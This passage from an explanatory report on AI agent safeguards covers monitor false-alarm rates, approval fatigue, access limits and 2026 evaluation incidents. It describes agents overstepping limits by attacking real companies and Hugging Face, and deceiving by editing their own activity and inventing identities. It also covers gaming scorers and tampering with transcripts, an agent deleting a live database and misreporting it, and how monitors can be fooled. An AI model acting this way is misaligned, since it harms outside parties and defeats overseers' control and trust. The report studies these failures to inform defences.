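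Agents told to be more suspicious of each other may ignore a colleague that has noticed a decisive fact. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In a separate test, one of four sources lied, and the weaker models believed it too readily. Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more or less trusting would fix one of these failures and worsen the other.

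A better remedy is to give the checker a source that the fault can't have affected. The faulty import changed the company's supplier file but not the bank's records. If the payments system checked the name on the account with the bank before paying, it would find another firm's name instead of Acme's. Ordinary software can make that comparison without relying on any of the four agents.

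## What narrow access and monitoring cost in practice

Checking the name on a bank account takes almost no effort, but most safeguards are more of a burden. Narrow access blocks some legitimate work, and each alert from a monitor takes up someone's time. The four views first disagree about which of these burdens a company can bear if it applies a safeguard strictly, to every agent and every job.

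### The false-alarm arithmetic

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a year, where a session is one job from start to finish, and 10 of those sessions are rogue. A monitor detects 95% of rogue sessions and falsely flags 1% of the others. On average, it produces 9.5 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a year, so only about one alert in 1,050 is true.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that looks for intruders on a network. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector and forget how rare the event is. The share of alerts that are true is

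$$P(R \mid A) = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

where $r$ is the share of sessions that are rogue, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate. For half the alerts to be true in the company's case, $f$ must fall to about 1 in 105,000. A better detection rate hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught every rogue session, $f$ would still have to be 1 in 100,000.

Allowing half of all alarms to be false may be too lenient. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Several of the intrusion detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to an acceptable rate.

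The result changes a great deal if rogue behaviour is common. In the table, the monitor stays the same and only the number of rogue sessions varies.

| Rogue sessions per million | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 80,000 | 76,000 | 9,200 | 89% |

The last row matches the 8% of runs in which Gemini 4 Neon cheated in Gray Swan's tests. A monitor can therefore be very useful against agents that cut corners on everyday tasks but nearly useless against rare sabotage.

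Ranking the alerts also helps, since most monitors produce a score and the company can raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold flags only half of the rogue sessions but just 1 in 10,000 of the harmless ones. Reviewers then get 5 true alerts and 100 false ones, so they miss more rogue sessions but have a hundredth of the work. This depends on rogue sessions scoring higher than the most unusual harmless ones.

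A second monitor can reduce false alerts even further if its errors are independent of the first's. If it has the same rates as the first, and the company acts only when both raise an alert, the company would act on 9 true alerts and 100 false ones. With a third such monitor, and all three required to agree, it would act on 8.6 true alerts and one false one.

Monitors used in practice are rarely independent of each other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks on the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again, this time with reasoning. The second check cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. If those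 rates held, a million actions of which 10 were dangerous would produce about 8 true alerts and 4,000 false ones.

Reviewing 10,000 false alerts a year may be affordable. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each and costs £40 an hour, the company pays about £33,000 a year, or £3,500 for each rogue session it finds. That is worth paying if a rogue session costs as much as the £40,000 invoice fraud. But this estimate holds only if the reviewer reads every alert with the same care.

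### How people handle permission requests

Coding agents provide the best evidence on this, because many ask a person before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's account of its two checks reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove people are careless.

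Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Each worked through a coding session in which the researchers had replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 13.6% of them refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If the company's reviewers were no more alert than the average tester, they would recognise 1.3 of the 9.5 true alerts, at about £26,000 each. If they recognised only 5% of the true alerts, each would cost about £70,000, which is more than the value of the fraud. An investigator who spends five minutes on a case should do better than a tester clicking through prompts, but these estimates show how much the cost depends on reviewers' attention.

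Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make an automated check the default. The testers also were not risking their own code. Academic surveys avoid both problems, though they rely on self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

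Knowing about the danger didn't make people more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more problems and face more approval requests.

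Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 48% said they read permission requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, a fifth approved them by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the requests defeated the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About three-quarters said they looked harder at the riskier requests, those to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

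An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) casts doubt on the inference that fewer requests would get more attention. Yan, who had no institutional or corporate sponsor, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

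| | Approved every action | Set standing rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-task actions approved when asked | 40% | 67% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with standing rules got fewer requests but approved more of the actions that they should have questioned. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. Some of the extra actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and people with standing rules were asked only about actions that their rules hadn't already settled. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue, but it also doesn't support the idea that people examine requests more carefully when they get fewer of them.

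Approval requests are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports about agents and files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. Prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files contributed to 31.

### What the makers of coding agents changed

Until spring 2026, someone tired of approving requests in Claude Code could confine the agent to a sandbox or switch the requests off. Many people switched them off, which was less safe. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions in June 2026 started with permission checks bypassed. About half of command-line users had also written standing rules for commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff.

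Both companies responded by giving most of the decisions to a second model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this as a preview in March, and in August it became the default for new sessions on several of the company's subscription plans. OpenAI released its version in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect within OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions:

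- 9,280 took place inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 would have left the sandbox, and previously a person would have had to approve each one.
- The reviewing model approved 713 of those and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. It stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

When Anthropic's reviewing model refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and tries something else. A person becomes involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm rate of 0.4% would overwhelm a human reviewer, but under this arrangement it only means that the agent occasionally has to retry.

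The model still allows some harm. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But it had missed 17% of the real cases of overstepping, mostly because it recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled OpenAI's reviewer in tests, and that it offers no protection against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

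### Access held and access used

Narrow access avoids many of these decisions because an agent can't ask for approval to use a tool it doesn't have. But agents often have far more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A user asks it to summarise the open problems in one project, which requires two read-only tools. A common type of access key gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them on every project the user can access.

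Broader measurements suggest that this is typical. Parkinson and colleagues cite research that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. They also cite a security vendor's analysis of cloud services, which found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The first figure is better evidence because security vendors benefit from alarming numbers, but neither study measured AI agents specifically.

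*SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities, and ran suspect ones with and without the questionable action to see if the task still succeeded. It confirmed that 6,590 skills, just under 10%, took actions that the user's task didn't need or authorise. Models can add to the problem by choosing a more powerful tool than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test in which 6 of 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases.

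Excess access persists partly because it saves trouble, as it did for the company in the procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners. Narrowing it takes work, and it isn't always clear which permissions to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services and found that sometimes two different permissions are each enough for a task and neither is narrower than the other, so there is no single "least access" and somebody has to choose.

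Keeping an agent limited to a safe set of tools may be difficult. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), most programs that connect agents to tools offer no easy way to set such a limit, and almost all add new tools automatically when a supplier releases them. Broad access also fills the model's input with tool descriptions. The paper reports that GitHub's official package had over 90 tools, whose descriptions alone took up more than 46,000 tokens.

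Parkinson and colleagues propose making access easier to change. An agent would start with very little access and use a budget that refills to borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Permission to read might take 1 unit, to write 3 and to administer 9. These amounts would rise by half once the session had involved any one of untrusted input, sensitive data or a way to change things or send them outside. They would triple once it had involved two, and the system would refuse the third. The agent could see the amounts, so it could pick a tool that needed fewer units or return access it no longer needed. It is still unclear how well this would work in practice.

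### Delay, logs and privacy

Approval requests take time even when people hardly read them. The participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, a person would need more than an hour and a half to answer the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample. An agent working overnight would have to wait until morning for the first answer. Anthropic reports that users of its automated review on team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes, though the teams that adopted it may have been more productive already.

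Reviewing logs after the event avoids the wait, but a model that reads all of the company's million sessions has to process 20 billion tokens if the average transcript has 20,000. Storing only the names of the tool calls leaves less to read but loses evidence such as hidden instructions. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

A complete log also creates a second copy of everything the agent has read, including contracts, emails and sometimes passwords. The six agencies warn that agent systems gather so much sensitive information in one place that they attract attackers. Sending the log to an outside monitoring service adds another place it could leak from.

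A monitor can work without the agent's full transcript. Anthropic's reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, mainly so that hidden instructions and the agent's excuses can't sway it. But if an agent cancels a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

Privacy also limits what anyone can learn from real use. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Companies with the most sensitive work are probably the least likely to share data, so these figures may not apply to them.

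### Costs for three kinds of task

The burden of narrow access and monitoring depends heavily on the agent's work. The table compares three agents: one that copies standard forms into a database, the procurement agent, and one that does open-ended software work.

| Task | Cost of strict access limits | Cost of monitoring | What a company can afford to apply strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying forms | One set-up, and little lost work | Low, because any unusual step is a fault | Access limits |
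| Procurement | Most of the agent's discretion | A telephone call for each risky payment | Limits on payments, and a check on new bank details |
| Software work | Frequent changes to permissions, and blocked tasks | Automated review of actions that leave the sandbox | The sandbox, and a ban on a few irreversible actions |

The form-copying agent has the same task every day, and needs to read one folder and add rows to one table. Its operators can monitor it with a simple rule, such as one new row for each form, and get very few false alarms.

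For procurement, the company can make monitoring affordable by checking only the invoices that arrive with new bank details. Suppose it pays 24,000 invoices a year, 480 of them have new bank details, and one of those 480 is fraudulent. The reviewer would then find one fraud in 480 checks instead of one in 24,000. A ten-minute call to the supplier about each of the 480 takes 80 hours a year and costs £3,200 at the same £40 an hour, much less than the £40,000 it could save. Honest suppliers who change banks would also have to wait a little longer for their money.

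Software work is the hardest to restrict. After summarising the problems in a project, the coding assistant may have to change code to fix one, and its next task may involve another project. Designs such as CaMeL, which set the plan in advance, complete fewer tasks when the work has many steps. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new ability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

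In OpenAI's sample, 93% of the actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review, and programmers can usually undo mistakes in code. This suggests a workable compromise in which a company gives the agent plenty of freedom inside a sandbox, has a model review actions that reach outside it, and forbids a few actions outright. Anthropic's review, for example, is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or passwords to outsiders.

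Few companies seem to match the safeguards to the task in this way. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much freedom they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from writing documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to check the agents' requests less closely. If a company leaves these settings to individual developers, one may supervise a risky job closely while another barely supervises the same job.

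## Whether the incidents of 2026 came from faulty set-ups or faulty agents

Testers sometimes have good reason to turn off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because they can't measure how well a model hacks without letting it try. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in tests of this kind had targeted real people or companies.

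The disclosures started a dispute about whether the test set-ups or the agents were at fault. If the set-ups were at fault, better isolation should prevent a repeat, and companies that use agents for ordinary work have less to fear. Faulty agents, however, could behave the same way on any hard task that they can finish by forbidden means.

### AISI: internet access granted on purpose

In late July, AISI was comparing two practice networks, on which agents try to break into simulated machines and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times and deliberately gave the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

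In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project, then created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to real people and tried to persuade them to run harmful code. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

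The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considers this incident its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

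On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation itself. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Later agents could pick up what earlier ones had left, so nine in 43 may overstate how often a fresh agent would behave this way.

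### OpenAI: agents that left their test environment

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. They ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access and installed software through a shared internal service. In May, during earlier training, agents had begun to leave each other messages on this service. They did not have to break in to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing packages.

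OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what followed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the research network. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and notice the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken administrator control of the shared service. They take it offline. |
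| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume after repairs. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation, then to connect its agents with the intrusion. |
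| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the programs that process datasets on Hugging Face's live systems. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It also reports that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms, and that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

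OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' transcripts. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, posting over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

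The attack served very little purpose. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the answers that the benchmark would accept. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and they believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't implemented any such check. METR concludes that the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

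OpenAI and The Decoder say the agents had a simpler motive, to steal the solutions. METR's account rests on more detailed evidence. An AI classifier labelled the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, 97 as showing interest in the scorer and 89 as showing interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or transcripts for about 30%, though METR had no time to check these labels carefully.

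### Anthropic: internet access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in 141,006 runs. Each agent had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's machines. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the test environment, built by the security company Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

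| Model | What the agent did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. | It recognised that the company was real and carried on. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used one security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database. | PyPI removed the package within about an hour. The session timed out while the agent was preparing another. |
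| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. | It concluded that the target was real and stopped. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. | Anthropic discovered the run about seven months later. |

Nothing raised an alarm during these runs. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic's first search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as serious.

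### Granted access and broken containment

In both AISI's and Anthropic's tests, the agents' access included the internet because their connections allowed it, even though Anthropic stated otherwise in its prompts. These agents exceeded their task without breaking out of containment. OpenAI's agents began the same way, by using a login they had been given to write messages, but then attacked the systems meant to contain them.

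In all three cases, internet access gave the agents no right to enter anyone else's database. The outside companies' permission checks were the last barrier, and several of them failed. A misused connection can therefore lead to an ordinary break-in elsewhere, which makes these cases more serious than a procurement agent approving a bad invoice.

The remedy also depends on whether the agents were given access or broke containment. Closing the connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI had already closed the direct connection, and its agents found another way out.

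### What "adversarial" means here

All three organisations describe agents pursuing an assigned task. AISI's agents were trying to solve the challenge, and OpenAI's were trying to get a passing score. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* repeats AISI's description of the attacks as "unprompted". The word is accurate in that nobody told the agents to target real people, but the testers had told them to solve a hacking challenge.

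The word "adversarial" therefore describes the agents' conduct better than their purpose. An agent that invents identities to pressure a software maintainer is treating that person as an opponent, and OpenAI's agents treated the scorer the same way. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained altered tool results, all from small tests. But the reviewers saw only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. These agents were still rogue in the broad sense, because cheating on a test defeats the tester's aim of measuring ability.

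The lack of a hostile purpose isn't very reassuring. A criminal weighs the gain against the risk of arrest, so few would break into a company to improve an exam mark, but about 700 agents did so for a mark they could already have had. Defenders therefore can't assume that an agent with a trivial task will use only mild methods.

### The case against the set-ups

Anthropic first judged that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around the model.) Its agents had been told that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. AISI also accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, and AISI had never told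 the agents to leave outsiders alone.

Several outside commentators mainly blame the set-ups. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* blames giving hacking agents internet access and relying on prompts to contain them, and complains that the coverage has fed a dystopian narrative. Willison (2026) emphasises that AISI had turned the safety filters off. Security experts quoted by Simmons (2026) conclude that organisations need stronger operational controls.

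OpenAI's experiments provide the best evidence that the set-ups were at fault. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Such attacks were less than a hundredth as frequent with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products as with the sparse prompts used in research. The result is preliminary, but few changes to a model's training have had so large an effect.

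The tasks also pushed agents towards cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and the benchmark's creators think some are impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with solvable tasks seldom had a reason to look for the board.

### The case against the agents

A bad set-up doesn't explain why agents carried on when they knew they shouldn't. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined show an agent considering whether to alert a person, and none alerted anyone. In AISI's test, some agents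 overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

OpenAI concluded that the incident reflects "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". Anthropic moved towards a similar view. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, withdraws much of the company's July interpretation and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

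The main evidence comes from the Mythos 5 run, in which the agent repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, only about 1% of the agent's actions came with a clear statement that the system was real.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs that the internet was real, just before the agent committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the agent said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%. The agent went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. It stopped trying to publish by that route only when the tool's output explicitly stated that the machine it had reached was live on the public internet.

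In another experiment, the agent received a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Anthropic varied how many turns the agent took between the reminder and its next decision.

| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Both sides can use this result. One sentence about scope, which the original prompts lacked, stopped the agent nine times out of ten. But the effect fell by more than half after three turns, and the original run had over 1,800 actions. A company can't rely on an instruction at the start of a long job if the agent's own earlier actions weaken its effect so quickly.

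The research model's decision to stop by itself is weaker evidence of good aims than it first seemed. In July, Anthropic took the decision as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

### What the outside reviews can settle

METR's review establishes that many agents knew they were out of bounds, but it can't explain why they were willing to act that way, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement also excluded whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that any redactions important to the conclusions were disclosed.

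The reviewers had six days on site and over a thousand transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warned that the model's summaries may have been too charitable. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that this methodology "would fail catastrophically" against "the real deal". Another commenter found the limits on the review surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the reviewers back to see more.

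METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents, and the terms cover transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees. That review could reveal more about the causes than the one at OpenAI. AISI plans to have METR review its incident too.

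### How the two causes combine

The evidence favours a combined explanation. A rough way to express it is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{opening})$$

where an opening is a run in which the agent can't easily finish its task as intended and has a forbidden way to get further. The set-up largely determines the first factor, and the model largely determines the second.

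Anthropic recreated a faulty set-up to estimate how often models would exploit it. The task was misconfigured so that its only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, though always after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

Suppose one test run in 1,000 contains such an opening. Over 10,000 runs, Mythos 5 would cause harm about eight times and the newer models about three times. If the testers kept Mythos 5 but eliminated nine openings out of ten, the expected number of harmful runs would fall to about 0.8. In this example, fixing the set-up helps more than switching to a newer model, and testers can do it straight away.

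It also explains how harm can be rare overall but likely in the wrong conditions. Anthropic's count of seven harmful runs in 481 million transcripts is weak evidence of how trustworthy the models are, because in nearly all the other runs the models had no comparable opportunity to do harm.

The formula doesn't hold in OpenAI's case, because the agents created their own opening. A sufficiently capable and persistent model raises both factors. A model's faults can also come from faults in an earlier set-up. OpenAI found that some of its training tasks had broken or missing tools, and that agents earned rewards when they worked around this by interfering with systems they weren't meant to touch. This behaviour became more common over at least one of the training runs that produced the research model. Repairing the faulty tasks doesn't remove the behaviour from a model that has already learned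 it.

### Incidents in ordinary use

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, but says it can't yet tell how likely it is. Incidents with agents in everyday jobs give some idea of how much of the behaviour seen in tests also occurs in ordinary use.

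The best-known incident is the Replit case, which OWASP uses to illustrate rogue agents. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway and incorrectly told him that the data could not be restored.

Lemkin was using the agent for an ordinary programming job. He had not set it an impossible puzzle or switched off any hacking filters, and the agent used only access it had been given. The incident can again be explained by a faulty set-up or a faulty agent. Replit's set-up let an agent that was still developing an application alter live data, and the company responded by separating development databases from live ones. But the agent also ignored a direct instruction and then gave a false account of the result.

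The agent that published a personal attack on a matplotlib maintainer is closer to AISI's case. Both agents put pressure on a maintainer who stood in their way, although the AISI agent's code was malicious and it used false identities. The matplotlib agent was not in a test, so it is unlikely to have the excuse that it believed everything was simulated.

*Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by Anthropic's testing partner Irregular, describes an experiment in which agents did routine company work on a real network that the researchers had built. The agents' instructions didn't mention attacks or security. In some situations, agents still exploited weaknesses in company systems, disabled defences or secretly sent out confidential company information. In several instances, one agent persuaded another to take a malicious action. The experiment shows that agents can start hacking without being given a hacking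 task, but "in some situations" could mean many runs or very few.

These cases are good evidence that overstepping carries over from tests to ordinary work. Anthropic's data also support this, since it found serious harm that users hadn't explicitly asked for in a small percentage of the flagged Claude Code sessions it examined. There is much less evidence that anything on the scale of the Hugging Face attack would happen in ordinary work. That attack took tens of thousands of agents launched together, some with budgets for several days of work, and most companies run nothing like that.

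### What each approach would have supplied

The four approaches to safeguards would have led to different measures in each case:

| Case | Access limits | Monitoring | Training and inspection | Design of connected systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A short list of permitted sites for downloading tools | A monitor that watches the run and can block actions | Training against deceiving outsiders to finish a task | Removing each run's leftovers before another agent can find them |
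| OpenAI | No shared login, and no route from the sandbox to other systems | Review of the agents' reasoning as they work | Ending rewards for tampering with infrastructure | A separate package service for each agent |
| Anthropic | No internet connection | A monitor that can block attacks on outside systems | Training to weigh evidence fairly and stop when in doubt | Little, because each agent worked alone |
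| Replit | No power to delete live data | A person's approval for every deletion | Training to obey a freeze and report honestly | Separate development and live databases |
| matplotlib | No right to publish without approval | Review of posts about named people | Training to accept a refusal | Little, because one agent acted alone |

Access limits are the simplest remedy for Anthropic's incidents and for Replit's, because the tasks didn't require the access that made the damage possible. AISI's agents needed the internet for tools, but they didn't need the freedom to contact anyone they chose. AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests and will require a justification for internet access each time. OpenAI's case shows the weakness of relying on one barrier. The company now requires separate layers of isolation for risky work, so that a single flaw doesn't let an agent escape.

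The companies have tested how their current monitoring systems would have responded. In preliminary experiments, the model that reviews actions in OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Anthropic's results are more mixed. Its new live monitors catch the behaviour reliably, and the automated review in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 run because it concluded from the agent's claims that nothing was real. Some of these monitors were built after the incidents, when the companies knew what to look for, so the figures probably overstate how well they work.

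Better training would have helped in every case, but a model that still does serious harm in 30% of recreated openings can't be the only protection. The design of the system connecting the agents mattered most at OpenAI. METR believes the agents together reached goals that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even over a long run. One agent worked out how to get data from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds were using or extending the discovery. Without the message board, the other agents would not have learned of it.

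A monitor's usefulness also depends on how people respond to its warnings. OpenAI's alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders traced the alert to the right evaluation but let the agents continue.

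## Whether an agent can be stopped before the harm spreads

People who favour monitoring can say of OpenAI's June alert that the monitor worked and the response failed. People who favour access limits can reply that any safeguard that needs people to act in time will often fail this way. The disagreement is about how quickly a company can act. A company that can notice misuse and shut an agent down before much harm follows can reasonably give it broad access, while a slower company has to rely on the limits it set beforehand.

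### Where the time goes

The response to a misbehaving agent runs from its first harmful action to the alert, then to a person's decision, the shutdown, and the removal of whatever the agent left behind. The number of actions that take place along the way is

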